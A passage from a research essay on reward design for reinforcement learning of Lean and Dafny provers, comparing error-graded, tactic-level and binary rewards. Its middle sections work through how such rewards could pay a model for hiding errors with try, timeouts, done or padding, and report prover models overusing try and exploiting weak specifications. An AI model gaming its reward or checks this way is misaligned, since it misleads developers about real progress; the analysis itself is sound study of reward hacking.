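Removing the first-error rule did more harm. In that variant, tactics after the first error got the mild penalty as long as Lean reported no error on them. The score on MiniF2F fell to 58.2% at 64 samples, and the score on ProofNet fell to 18.3%. On MiniF2F this was worse than ignoring error positions, which suggests that Lean's error reports are unreliable for tactics after the first error.

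The choice of which token received the score had as large an effect as the choice of reward. Spreading each tactic's score over all its tokens gave 57.8% on MiniF2F at 64 samples, and putting it on the last token gave 57.5%, both about the same as the binary reward. Using the tactic scores without the ordinary advantage also did little, reaching 56.8%, almost exactly where STP-Lean had started. Because Kim and Yun compared all these variants on the test sets, some of the main version's lead may come from picking the best of several close settings.

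The effect of the time limit can also be mistaken for an effect of the reward. Kim and Yun tried limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds and got the best overall results with 15. They suggest that a short limit teaches the model to write concise proofs. By contrast, Milikic and colleagues, using a different prover, got a lower single-attempt score with a 13-second limit than with a 60-second one. They also rechecked timed-out proofs with a larger budget, and 58.1% of those that finished were valid. A pipeline that scores timeouts as failures can therefore mislabel correct proofs, however it handles error messages.

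### Steps that run but lead nowhere

Kim and Yun describe how their method failed on a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to show that if a function f from integers to integers satisfies f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b, then f is either zero everywhere or has the form f(z) = 2z + c.

The trained model assumed the equation, substituted nine pairs of small numbers, simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic. `omega` failed because the remaining goal involved an unknown function and statements about all integers, which it can't handle. The failing tactic scored −0.10. Each substitution scored only −0.05 because Lean had accepted it, although the substitutions did not advance the proof. A good step in a nearly finished proof would also have scored −0.05.

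The same attempt shows a drawback of the first-error rule. The theorem is an equivalence, and the second half of the attempt deals with the other direction. That half comes after `omega` in the text, so all of it scores −0.10 whether or not it is correct.

An obvious remedy is to measure progress as well as errors. Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025), in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, had tried this with ReProver, a model that writes one tactic at a time and has Lean run it before continuing. An invalid tactic earned 0. A valid one earned

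$$R = 2\ln\!\left(1 + e^{(g_{\text{before}} - g_{\text{after}})/2}\right),$$

where the two values of g are the numbers of open goals before and after the tactic. Closing one goal earns about 1.95, leaving the number unchanged earns 1.39, and splitting one goal into two earns 0.95. A step that achieves nothing thus gets about 70% of the reward for closing a goal, and more than a necessary split into cases.

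After training, Lean accepted 51.01% of the model's top eight tactic suggestions at each point, up from 40.77%. The share of theorems it proved barely rose, from 52.76% to 53.21% on the standard test and from 40.86% to 41.11% on a harder one. Rajaee and colleagues give no measure of spread for these figures. They also found that the trained model proved the same number of theorems in up to 20% less time.

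Rajaee and colleagues also trained versions that learned only whether a tactic was valid. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows the model pairs of outputs and raises the probability of the preferred one. In each pair, Lean had accepted the preferred tactic and rejected the other. In the most closely measured version, the share of valid tactics rose to 44.75%, but the share of theorems proved fell to 50.85%. Versions trained on a fixed set of pairs, collected once from the original model, proved only 31% to 36% of theorems.

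This is some of the most direct evidence that a model can make fewer errors without finding more proofs. Rajaee and colleagues suspect that the pairs taught the model to prefer longer tactics, because valid tactics in the data tended to be longer. The method can still be useful in a larger system. *BFS-Prover* (2025) also used tactics that caused Lean errors as the rejected examples in DPO, alongside ordinary training on successful proofs.

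*OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) added a category for the steps that Kim and Yun's method treats too leniently. It graded tactics by their outcome in a proof search. A tactic that caused an error got utility 0, a valid tactic that led only to unfinished branches got 1, and a tactic on the path to a completed proof got 2. Each training pair set a tactic from a completed proof against an alternative from the same point, either an error or a valid dead end, so a tactic had to do more than avoid an error to be preferred.

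Their example is an inequality about a sum of terms u log(u/v) − u + v, where u and v are positive. Each term is at least zero, so the sum is too. A common tactic splits the sum into two parts, one with u log(u/v) − u and one with v. Lean accepts the split, and the second part is easy to bound. But the first part can be negative, so the proof can't be completed that way.

Only a search can label a tactic a dead end, and the label depends on how long the search runs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some tactics marked as dead ends might lead to a proof with more computing time. OptProver solved more than 55% of a new set of 400 optimization problems, but that result reflects the whole training process, which also included new textbook material and repeated rounds of learning from the model's own proofs.

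### Bonuses for accepted proofs

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) took a more cautious approach. It gave every failed proof the same reward. A proof that Lean accepted earned a fixed reward plus a weighted sum of three terms, one each for tactic count, automation and state change.

The tactic-count term is the number of tactics in the proof. The automation term is the average "power" of those tactics, taken from a hand-made list in which commands such as `ring`, `simp` and `linarith` rank highly because they can replace many manual steps. The state-change term measures how far a tactic reduces the number of goals:

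$$R_{\text{state change}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{g_{\text{after}}}{g_{\text{before}}}\right).$$

This reward is 1 when a tactic closes every goal and 0 when the number of goals stays the same or grows. Unlike the reward in ReProver's training, it gives no credit for a tactic that makes no progress.

Ji and colleagues tested each term separately, with a weight of 1.0, on a seven-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover. The model solved 63.1% of MiniF2F with 32 samples before training and 68.4% after training on success and failure alone. Compared with that second score, adding the tactic count gave 69.2% (about two more problems), adding automation gave 68.0% (about one fewer), and adding state change gave 67.2% (about three fewer). Without a reported spread, these differences are not convincing evidence that any of the terms helped or hurt.

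The small gain from the tactic count is also hard to interpret. Ji and colleagues explain that shorter proofs are often more elegant, but the tactic-count term as printed has a positive weight and grows with the number of tactics, so it would reward longer proofs. They conclude that the structured rewards gave no favourable results and leave the question open.

This experiment can't show whether grading failed proofs helps, because Ji and colleagues didn't grade any. They also had little need to, because they chose problems that the model already solved between one-eighth and one-half of the time, and their training algorithm discards groups in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds.

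Training pipelines got more from error messages by showing them to the model. When an attempt failed, the pipeline added Lean's message to the text and the model wrote a revised proof. Reinforcement learning without this step raised the Kimina model from 63.1% to 65.5%, while training with it reached 68.4%. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B did not improve on 75.6% without the messages, but reached 76.6% with them. In both cases the reward still depended only on success or failure, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting.

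### Counting failures by kind

The strongest result for a graded reward comes from program verification. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and in Python with a verifier called Nagini. The user specifies what a program must do, and the verifier turns this into a list of facts to prove, called obligations. An automatic solver tries to prove each one and reports any it can't.

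Ma and colleagues sort the obligations into five categories: conditions that must hold when a function ends, conditions that must hold when another function calls it, safety checks such as array bounds, facts that a loop must preserve, and proof that the program terminates. If a task has N_c obligations in category c and the verifier reports e_c failures there, the score is

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c \max(0, N_c - e_c)/N_c}{\sum_c w_c},$$

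with sums over the categories that the task uses. For writing code, the weight w_c is 1.0 for conditions at the end of a function, 0.5 for calling conditions and safety, and 0.25 for the rest. Suppose a task has three conditions at the end of a function and three safety checks. A program that misses one of the end conditions and passes everything else scores (2/3 + 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.78.

A complete proof earns a further 2 points, so no partial proof can score close to it. A program that doesn't compile produces no list of failed obligations, so the formula would give it a perfect 1. Ma and colleagues set the score of such programs to 0 instead.

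They compared this reward with a binary one on a 35-billion-parameter model, keeping the other training settings the same. When the model had to write both the program and its proof in Dafny, 93.5% of test tasks were verified after training with the graded reward, compared with 71.0% for the binary reward and 66.1% before training. When the model was given a working program and only had to write the proof, the results were nearly the same, at 76.7% for the graded reward and 75.2% for the binary one.

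Ma and colleagues attribute the larger gain to groups in which every attempt fails, where a binary reward gives no training signal. That is plausible but doesn't explain the contrast between the tasks, since the untrained model scored about the same on both (66.1% and 67.4%). The code-writing runs also used a second model to repair proofs, with a separate version trained under each reward. For every method, Ma and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best test score, which inflates all the figures. Even so, the gap of more than 22 points is far larger than any in the Lean experiments.

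Some of the work went into preventing models from making their task easier. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) scored Dafny programs by compiler and verifier results, and the verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Much of this gain was suspect because the model had learned to exploit weak specifications without implementing the intended program. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks, training with several rounds of feedback raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. In *Re:Form* (2025), the model wrote the specifications itself and learned to write ones too weak to be useful. To prevent such shortcuts, Ma and colleagues subtract points from any program that alters the specification or assumes what it should prove.

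They also count the obligations before the model starts, so the model can't improve its score by creating easy ones and proving them. A theorem in Lean has no fixed list of obligations, because the number of goals depends on the tactics in the attempt.

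## Why can a graded reward pay for hiding an error?

Without a fixed list of obligations, an error-graded reward for Lean proofs depends on which errors Lean reports for each attempt. Two attempts that prove equally little can produce different errors, and training then favours one of them for its layout alone.

The argument for this is based on calculating incentives, not on observing trained models. Kim and Yun, whose reward is closest to the ones considered here, do not report a model learning to hide errors. The argument also does not require the model to intend to hide them, because training makes attempts that score well more likely.

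### Four versions of one failed proof

Let A, B and C be three inequalities, and suppose that `nlinarith` can't prove any of them. This tactic extends `linarith` by also multiplying assumptions together. A model has to prove "A and B and C", and it writes one of these four attempts:

```lean
-- with bullets
refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩
· nlinarith
· nlinarith
· nlinarith

-- as a plain chain
refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩ <;> nlinarith

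-- as a chain with try
refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩ <;> try nlinarith

-- with a separate have for each part
have hA : A := by try nlinarith
have hB : B := by try nlinarith
have hC : C := by try nlinarith
exact ⟨hA, hB, hC⟩
```

The `refine` line splits the goal into three inequalities. All four attempts run the same tactic on these inequalities, and none proves any of them. The error counts below follow from Lean's rules but were not checked by running the code, and they may differ between versions of Lean.

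The bulleted attempt produces three errors, one at each `nlinarith`, because Lean recovers after each failing bullet. *Catching all tactic errors* (Breitner, 2023) reports that a program testing whether a tactic solves a goal cannot rely on catching exceptions alone, because of this behaviour.

The plain chain also produces three errors, but all at the same position, since `nlinarith` occurs only once. A version of Lean that stopped at the first failure would log only one error, and a training program that merged errors with the same position would count only one.

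In the chain with `try`, Lean discards all three failures. The proof block then ends with three goals left over, and Lean logs a single unsolved-goals error that lists A, B and C.

The attempt with separate `have` statements also catches every failure, yet it still produces three errors. Each `have` opens its own proof block, and each block ends with an unsolved goal. Lean then continues as if the statement had been proved, so the final `exact` raises no error. Catching failures therefore reduces the number of errors only when several failures share one block.

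Small choices of syntax can also change how many errors Lean reports. In a 2024 thread on the Lean community's chat server, Floris van Doorn compared two short proofs containing the same mistake inside a `have`. With the word `by` before the faulty part, Lean reported only the mistake. Without it, Lean also reported "no goals to be solved" on the next line, where nothing was wrong.

### Scoring the four versions

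Suppose one reward subtracts 0.1 for each error. A second grades errors by kind, subtracting 0.1 for a tactic that fails but only 0.05 for an unsolved-goals error. A third grades tactics by position, using Kim and Yun's scores of −0.05 for each tactic before the first error and −0.10 for each tactic from that error onward.

The third needs an extra decision, because an unsolved-goals error is reported at the word `by`, which is not a tactic. The table therefore gives one result where an error at `by` marks no tactic, and another where it marks the tactic that contains the `by`, if there is one, and everything after it. Only `refine`, `have`, `exact` and `nlinarith` count as tactics.

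| Attempt | Errors | By number | By kind | By position, `by` ignored | By position, `by` counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets | 3 specific | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Plain chain | 3 specific | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Chain with `try` | 1 unsolved-goals | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Separate `have`s with `try` | 3 unsolved-goals | −0.30 | −0.15 | −0.35 | −0.70 |

The chain with `try` gets the best score in three of the four columns. The separate `have`s gain nothing when the reward is based on the number of errors, but their penalty halves when it is based on the kind of error.

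Some of the differences have nothing to do with catching errors. The plain chain hides no failure, but by position it scores 0.20 better than the bulleted attempt because it has two tactics instead of four, and every tactic in a failed proof lowers the score. The Lean reference recommends the bulleted layout, but that layout does not score higher than the plain chain in any column.

### Groups with no success

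The effect of these scores on training depends on the rest of the group. Scoring the four attempts by number, as one group, gives rewards of −0.3, −0.3, −0.1 and −0.3, with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.087. The chain with `try` gets an advantage of +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. If the program uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, the advantages are +1.50 and −0.50.

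A penalty of 0.001 per error would give the same advantages, because the formula removes the scale of the rewards. More generally, if k of the G attempts have one error and the rest have three, each attempt with one error gets

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}.$$

In a group of 32 with only one such attempt, this is about +5.6, the same value that a binary reward gives to the only correct proof among 32.

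Under the formula, each attempt that catches its errors gains less as more attempts do the same, and the advantage is zero when all of them do. By then the model would have proved nothing new, even though the average number of errors would have fallen from three to one and a chart of errors during training would look like steady progress. The reward would also no longer serve its purpose of distinguishing between these failed attempts.

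An attempt that hides errors can also score higher than one that makes real progress. Suppose one attempt in the group proves A but leaves B and C unproved in their bullets, which gives it two errors. Two other attempts have three errors each, and the fourth is the chain with `try`, which proves nothing but has only one error. The attempt that proved A gets an advantage of about +0.30, while the chain with `try` gets +1.51. An attempt that proved both A and B would only tie with the chain, because it would also have one error.

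If the group includes a correct proof, the rewards might be 1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.3, with a mean of 0.075 and a standard deviation of about 0.54. The correct proof gets +1.71, the attempt with one error gets −0.32, and the other two get −0.69. Training now discourages all three failed attempts, but it discourages the one with a single error less strongly. The gap between that attempt and the other two falls from 2.31 to 0.37, about a sixth of what it was.

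In such a group, lowering the penalty to 0.01 per error shrinks the gap further, to 0.045. In a group where every attempt fails, lowering the penalty has no effect, because the error counts are the only source of variation and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. If the algorithm subtracted the mean without that division, the chain with `try` would get an advantage of +0.15 in the failed group, and a smaller penalty would reduce that advantage.

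The incentive to hide errors is thus strongest on problems the model can't yet solve, which are also the problems where developers would want a graded reward.

### Catching an error under the first-error rule

Kim and Yun's method is less prone to this problem. They add the tactic scores after computing the ordinary advantage, so the formula never enlarges the differences between those scores. A tactic before the error scores 0.05 higher than one after it in every group, whether or not the group contains a correct proof.

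Catching an error with `try` can still improve the score. A failed proof with six tactics and its first error at the third scores −0.50, because the first two tactics score −0.05 each and the other four score −0.10 each. Suppose the model puts `try` before the third tactic. If no later tactic raises an error and the unsolved-goals error marks no tactic, all six score −0.05 each and the total is −0.30. If the program counts `try` as a separate tactic, there are seven and the total is −0.35.

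These are all penalties, but a smaller penalty can work like a reward. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. When training pushes down two of them by different amounts, the one it pushes down less becomes more likely relative to the other.

However, the totals exaggerate how directly training favours `try`. Kim and Yun assign each tactic's score to that tactic's own first token and don't pass later scores back to earlier choices. At step three, `try` would score −0.05 and the bare tactic −0.10. The rest of the improvement is credited to the tactics that follow, even though `try` caused it.

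Kim and Yun also tested a version that does pass later scores back. Without discounting, the choice at step three in that version would account for −0.20 when `try` catches the error and −0.40 when it doesn't, so the incentive at that token would be four times as large. They rejected the version for other reasons: it made training unstable and solved 57.5% of the MiniF2F problems with 64 samples, against 59.2% for the main method.

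Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that a designer can add rewards for intermediate steps without changing which behaviour is best overall, provided that each added reward equals the change in a "potential" that depends only on the current state. The added rewards then sum to the final potential minus the starting one. If every attempt ends at the same potential, the added rewards give no advantage to a route that hides an error.

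Kim and Yun use this idea to interpret their scores and claim no formal guarantee. They set the potential to zero at the end of an attempt and work backwards, which gives a starting potential of 0.50 for the six-tactic proof with a reported error and 0.30 for the version that catches the error. But both attempts start from the same state, the statement to be proved with no tactics written yet, and a potential that depends only on the state can't have two values there. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and it gives no protection against hiding errors.

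### Where does an unsolved-goals error belong?

The total of −0.30 depends on how the training program treats an error at the word `by`. Kim and Yun don't say which tactic, if any, the program marks in that case. Their description suggests that it marks none, because they count a tactic as locally valid if it runs successfully, even when some goals remain. Their first-error rule depends on the earliest tactic that contains an error. If no tactic does, the natural reading is that every tactic gets the milder score.

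Other readings give different totals for the same six tactics. If the program assigns the error to the last tactic, on the view that the proof stopped short there, the total is −0.35. If it uses the error's starting position, which is the word `by`, all six tactics come after that position and score −0.10 each, for a total of −0.60. That is worse than the −0.50 for the reported error, so this reading discourages the model from hiding the error.

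Using the starting position creates a different problem. A proof that makes six sound steps and stops too early also scores −0.60, which is worse than a proof that fails at step three. The model could improve its score by adding `done` at the end, a tactic that fails if any goal remains. Lean would then report the error at `done`, so the first six tactics would score −0.05 each and `done` −0.10, for a total of −0.40. In a correct proof, `done` succeeds and changes nothing, so the model could always add it without lowering its score.

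The same trick works on a reward that measures how much of the text comes before the first error. That share is zero if the error is at `by` and nearly 100% if it is at a final `done`, even though the remaining goals are the same.

### Timeouts that score zero

An attempt that times out also avoids an error report, and Kim and Yun give it a score of zero. In a group with no correct proof, the six-tactic example gets −0.50 if Lean reports the error at step three, −0.30 if `try` hides it, and 0 if the attempt times out.

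This difference remains even when the group contains a correct proof. If one attempt in four succeeds, a failed attempt gets −0.88 on the first token of each tactic before the error. A timed-out attempt gets −0.83 if the usual formula applies to its zero scores, or −0.58 if the program leaves out the tactic term.

Kim and Yun's example prompt makes timeouts easier to reach because it includes the line `set_option maxHeartbeats 0`, which switches off Lean's own limit on how much work a proof may take. Lean would otherwise stop a slow tactic and log an error, and the attempt would get the usual penalties. With the limit off, a slow tactic, such as a call to `nlinarith` with a long list of hints, can run until the training program ends the attempt.

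A reward that counted errors would make the effect larger. Suppose two of four attempts have three errors each, one has one error, and the fourth times out and scores zero. The timed-out attempt gets an advantage of about +1.35, the highest in the group, while the attempt with one error gets +0.58 and the other two get −0.96.

There is little evidence on whether this happens in practice. Kim and Yun plot reward, entropy and response length during training, but not the share of attempts that time out. The shortest time limit they tried, 5 seconds, gave the worst results, which they attribute to correct proofs needing more time. But a shorter limit also makes a score of zero easier to reach, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

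*IneqAgent* (2026), a system that searches for Lean proofs of inequalities, penalizes timeouts. One part of its score for a candidate proof adds 0.35 if the candidate compiles and subtracts 0.20 if a Lean check times out. This part can't fall below zero, and it is zero for every candidate the system has classed as failed, so the penalty matters only for candidates that have earned some credit. The example shows that a designer can score a timeout below other outcomes, but it isn't evidence about what a model would learn, because the score guides a search rather than training a model.

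### Padding in accepted proofs

The reward can also be distorted when a proof is accepted, because Kim and Yun give every tactic in an accepted proof a score of 1, including tactics that never ran. Suppose a model finishes a proof with `exact h` and then adds `<;> assumption` five times. No goals are left, so Lean never runs any of the five, but each still scores 1, the same as `exact h`.

If one attempt in four succeeds, the first token of each tactic in the accepted proof gets an advantage of +2.48 and every other token gets +1.73. Kim and Yun divide the sum for each attempt by its length, so adding tokens doesn't automatically increase the attempt's weight. Padding helps only if it raises the number of tactics per token. For a proof with six tactics in 120 tokens, the average advantage per token is about 1.77. Adding five tactics of four tokens each raises it to about 1.79.

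That gain is small, and it doesn't reinforce the decision to keep writing. Once the proof is complete, the model can stop or write `<;>`, and both tokens get +1.73 because neither begins a tactic. The `assumption` after it gets the higher figure, but the `<;>` gets none of that extra credit. The more likely reason padding survives is that nothing removes it. A binary reward has the same weakness, since it reinforces every token of a correct proof equally.

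The incentive would be stronger with the bonuses for accepted proofs that Ji and colleagues tested. If unreachable tactics count, a tail of `<;> simp` would raise the tactic-count bonus as printed, as well as the automation bonus of any proof whose other tactics rank lower. These bonuses could reward text that does nothing, but they can't reward a model for hiding an error, because only accepted proofs receive them. *IneqAgent* also uses features of the text in its search score, counting new lines that begin with words such as `have` or `lemma` and leaving their validity to a separate check.

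### What works against hiding

The reward for a correct proof limits the incentive to hide errors, as the group with one success shows, but it gives the model no reason to stop writing `try`. In an ordinary sequence of steps, `try t` does the same as `t` whenever `t` succeeds, so Lean still accepts a correct proof when `try` is added. The main exception is inside `first`, where an alternative that can't fail prevents Lean from trying the ones after it.

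Sometimes `try` even helps the model succeed. If `nlinarith` proves A and B but not C, the plain chain fails. The chain with `try` leaves only C, and a later tactic can prove C. A binary reward would then reinforce `try` for a good reason, and the model might keep using it where it only hides a failure.

Another obstacle is that a caught failure tends to lead to more errors later, because tactics that needed the result of that step may fail too. Suppose the six-tactic proof has errors at steps three and five. If the model catches only the error at step five, its score doesn't change under Kim and Yun's rule, because everything from step three onward already scores −0.10. If it catches only the error at step three, the first reported error moves to step five and the total improves from −0.50 to −0.40. The model has to catch both to reach −0.30.

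The first-error rule makes partial hiding less useful but complete hiding more useful. When the only error is at step three, hiding it raises the total reward by 0.20, compared with 0.05 if only the failing tactic received the larger penalty. The rule is still defensible, since Kim and Yun's results were worse without it.

A habit also has to appear during training before the reward can reinforce it. If a model hides its errors in 1% of attempts, independently of each other, only about 4% of groups of four contain both a hidden and an unhidden version. Two other parts of Kim and Yun's training slow the spread of a new habit without preventing it. A penalty discourages moving away from the starting model, and clipping limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of a token.

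Kim and Yun found that average proof length stayed stable during training, which is evidence against a large increase in padding. It is much weaker evidence against an increase in caught errors, because `try` adds only one word. Limited exploration is also less of an obstacle when the model already has the habit. If the starting model catches its errors in 10% of attempts, about 34% of groups of four attempts include both some that catch errors and some that don't, so training can compare them from the first step.

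## Do trained provers write this way?

Before any training with tactic scores, STP-Lean attempted a problem from the 1960 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kim and Yun print the attempt, which ends like this:

```lean
  exact ⟨h_8, h_9⟩
  <;> assumption
  <;> assumption
  -- and seven more copies of the same line
```

None of the nine copies of `assumption` can run, because `exact` either closes the goal or fails. The attempt fails at an earlier `nlinarith`, and Lean reports that failure as usual, so the tail doesn't hide an error either. The graded reward would slightly discourage the tail, because the tail comes after the first error.

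The model trained with tactic scores wrote the other example, a successful proof of a ProofNet exercise. The exercise is to show that |1 + z|² + |1 − z|² = 4 for any complex number z with |z| = 1, and the proof ends like this:

```lean
  ring_nf
  <;> simp [h, Complex.normSq_eq_abs]
  <;> ring_nf
```

Here every part can run. The first `ring_nf` rearranges the goal. If that closes the goal, Lean skips the other two tactics. Otherwise, Lean runs `simp`, which may leave something for the last `ring_nf`. We can't tell from the text alone which of these happened.

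These examples don't suggest that the graded reward made chains more or less common. The trained model's proof of the Olympiad problem has no chain, and neither does the baseline's attempt at the exercise. The trained model's failed attempt at the 2019 Olympiad problem ends with several case splits chained to `simp_all` and `omega`, which can both run because the splits leave goals open. None of the five printed proofs uses `try`, `first`, `repeat` or `any_goals`, but five hand-picked proofs don't show how often a model uses these tactics.

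### Counting `try`

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover*, counted uses of `try` directly. They first trained a prover by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct proofs. They then trained it further with either DPO, DPO plus a length penalty, or GRPO. The table gives the averages per proof and the share of MiniF2F problems solved.

| Training | `try` per proof | Proof length | Solved with 32 samples | Solved with 3,200 samples |
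|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.50 | 298 | 57.5% | 62.7% |
| DPO | 10.89 | 486 | 60.3% | 64.6% |
| DPO with length penalty | 1.11 | 308 | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| GRPO | 5.16 | 355 | 60.5% | 63.1% |

GRPO more than tripled the use of `try`, and DPO raised it sevenfold. The proofs also got longer, but only by 19% with GRPO and 63% with DPO, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. Lin and colleagues describe the change as overfitting to "shortcuts" and relate it to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the designer wanted. They say `try` is often harmless and occasionally useful, but warn that overusing it produces ineffective proofs that take a long time to check.

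Most of the extra uses seem to have been unnecessary. The length penalty brought the average below the starting model's, yet the DPO score with 32 samples fell by only half a point, or about one of MiniF2F's 244 problems. With 3,200 samples it fell by 1.5 points, or about four problems, so some of the text the penalty discouraged may have helped on harder problems.

An average of 10.89 could mean about eleven uses in every proof, or about a hundred in one proof out of nine. The table doesn't separate accepted proofs from failed ones. It also counts each appearance of a word in the text, so a `try` whose contents succeeded counts the same as one that caught a failure. No one appears to have published similar counts for `first` or `any_goals`, or a count of any of these combinators in failed proofs alone.

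Still, Goedel-Prover used `try` 1.5 times per proof on average after imitation alone, so a reward that favoured caught errors would have had many uses to reinforce. This weakens one objection to the incentive argument, that a reward can only reinforce a habit the model already has.

Rewarding fewer errors probably didn't cause the increase, which Lin and colleagues attribute to shortcuts in general. Training can evidently make `try` much more common without such a reward.

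### Dead text in accepted proofs

Unreachable and no-op tactics are easier to find than caught failures, because a program can delete them and check that the proof still passes. In *LeanPolish*, Bourigault (2026) ran such a program on proofs from several AI systems and on human-written Mathlib files. The program deletes material a proof doesn't need and replaces some tactics with shorter ones. The table shows how much of the text it removed in a single pass.

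| Source of the proofs | Files | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, MiniF2F | 351 | 19.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, PutnamBench (university competition problems) | 19 | 6.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, a large workbook of problems | 29,750 | 5.5% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, 2025 Putnam competition | 11 | 2.6% |
| AxiomProver, 2025 Putnam competition | 12 | 1.3% |
| Aristotle, 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2 | 0.3% to 0.5% |
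| Human authors, Mathlib | 5,789 | 0.27% |

The MiniF2F proofs lost a share of their text about seventy times as large as the Mathlib files did. Some of the machine-written tails are very long. In one workbook proof, `ring_nf` closes the goal but is followed by a chain of about 25 more tactics, alternating between `simp_all` and `ring_nf`, that never run.

These totals do not measure how many failures were caught. Of the distinct edits the program made, 51.6% deleted unused, no-op or unreachable material. Unused material includes facts the model proved correctly but never needed. Another 47.6% replaced a working tactic with a shorter one, such as `simp` with `rfl`, and the rest merged repeated facts.

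A separate test on 500 random workbook files comes closer to measuring dead tactics. The full program removed 6.58% of the tokens, compared with 5.34% when Bourigault switched off the step that deletes unreachable and no-op tactics from `<;>` chains. Dead tactics in chains therefore make up roughly 1.2% of the tokens in that sample. Switching off the same step made no difference on 500 other files, chosen because they contained many `have` statements.

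The gap between Goedel-Prover-V2 and the newer systems may exist because the newer systems work as agents and can test a step before keeping it, so they have less need to add tactics just in case. But the samples are small, the problems differ, and Bourigault claims no trend. A few files can also dominate an average. On eight Putnam problems that both Seed-Prover and AxiomProver solved, the program removed 2.7% of Seed-Prover's text, but 84% of that came from two solutions, and nothing was removed from four of the others.

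The figures also depend on how long the program runs. When Bourigault repeated the PutnamBench run with less competition for computing time, the reduction rose from 6.1% to 11.9%. Running the program repeatedly until nothing changed raised the reduction to 16.1%, and the MiniF2F figure to 27.5%. The figures in the table are therefore better read as lower limits on what the program could remove.

### The linter results disagree

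Mathlib has a linter that reports tactics which leave the goals unchanged. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski et al., 2025) used it as the first step in shortening proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2. Deleting the reported tactics shortened 194 MiniF2F proofs by 9.2% on average and 75 PutnamBench proofs by 7.4%. Bourigault ran the linter on other Goedel-Prover-V2 proofs for the same two benchmarks and removed at most 0.002% of the text.

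The two papers average differently, but that doesn't explain the conflict. Gu and colleagues average the reduction over proofs, while Bourigault divides all the tokens removed by all the tokens in the sample. In Gu and colleagues' study, the average MiniF2F proof went from 334 tokens to 302, and the average PutnamBench proof from 1,468 to 1,359. Bourigault's method would put those reductions at 9.6% and 7.4%, nearly the same as the averages over proofs.

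The samples and the versions of Mathlib also differ, and Bourigault did not determine which difference matters. The version or the set-up seems more likely to explain the gap, since the same prover wrote both sets of proofs and the results differ by a factor of thousands. Running the linter on both samples under both versions would settle the question. Until someone does, the share of no-op tactics in this prover's work could be anything from almost none to about a tenth.

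Gu and colleagues also found that a model still wrote no-op tactics when it was shown Lean's error messages. They asked Goedel-Prover-V2 to repair failed attempts at shortening proofs, using those messages. The linter then cut the average repaired proof by about 10%, from 644 tokens to 576 on MiniF2F and from 877 to 788 on PutnamBench.

### What is known about failed proofs

Lean had accepted all the proofs that were shortened. There is less evidence about failed proofs, which are the ones an error-graded reward distinguishes between.

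*FormalMATH* (2025), a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, breaks down the errors of five provers. Between 44% and 93% of the failures, depending on the prover, were incomplete proofs that left important goals unresolved or relied on placeholders. Between 43% and 78% misused automatic tactics, for example by calling `nlinarith` without first proving the intermediate facts it needed. A single proof can count in both categories.

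You would expect a high share of incomplete proofs if provers often caught their errors, but also if they stopped early, wrote `sorry`, or used tactics such as `simp` that can succeed without finishing the proof. The breakdown can't distinguish between these explanations.

Counting error messages doesn't solve the problem, because the count leaves out caught failures. *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science* (2025) sorts the errors in failed proofs by type and attributes 42,247 of them, or 23%, to misused tactics. A typical case is a call to `aesop` on a goal it can't solve. A prover that put `try` in front of every call to `aesop` would appear to misuse tactics less often.

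*MathAdv* (2026) describes failed proofs that repeat the same rewriting or command many times without changing what remains to be proved, much like the nine copies of `assumption`. This can happen without a combinator, because a rewrite can succeed repeatedly while moving two terms back and forth. The pattern shows that a model can write long stretches of Lean that raise no error and make no progress.

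### Possible causes

The usual explanation is that a binary reward doesn't penalise useless text. Gu and colleagues argue that provers rewarded only for correctness learn to write proofs that are correct but full of redundant steps. In *Proofs and the tools they use* (2025), Heather Macbeth, a mathematician who has written several of Mathlib's tactics, compared AI-written Lean proofs with versions cleaned up by hand and found much of one competition solution irrelevant. Macbeth concluded that the model did not understand how much `linarith` and `simp` could do by themselves.

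That explains why dead text survives, but not why a model writes it. One reason is that Goedel-Prover writes a whole proof without seeing Lean's response, so it can't check whether `ring_nf` will close a goal or leave something for `simp`. Putting `simp` on the next line causes an error if no goals remain, whereas `<;> simp` is safe in both cases. A binary reward therefore favours the chain for a good reason, even though many chains will end in tactics that never run.

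People write this way too when only the result matters. Gu and colleagues filtered out easy theorems with a macro that runs sixteen tactics in a loop, each behind its own `try`. But uncertainty doesn't explain the nine copies of `assumption`, because `exact` never leaves a goal for them. This looks more like a pattern that the model copied and failed to stop repeating.

Imitation can carry such patterns from one prover to the next, as long as they don't stop Lean from accepting the proof. Lin and colleagues built their training data in rounds. In the first, an older prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, wrote 16 proofs for each statement. If Lean accepted several, the researchers kept one at random. They trained a new model on the results, used it to write more proofs, and continued this way for eight rounds.

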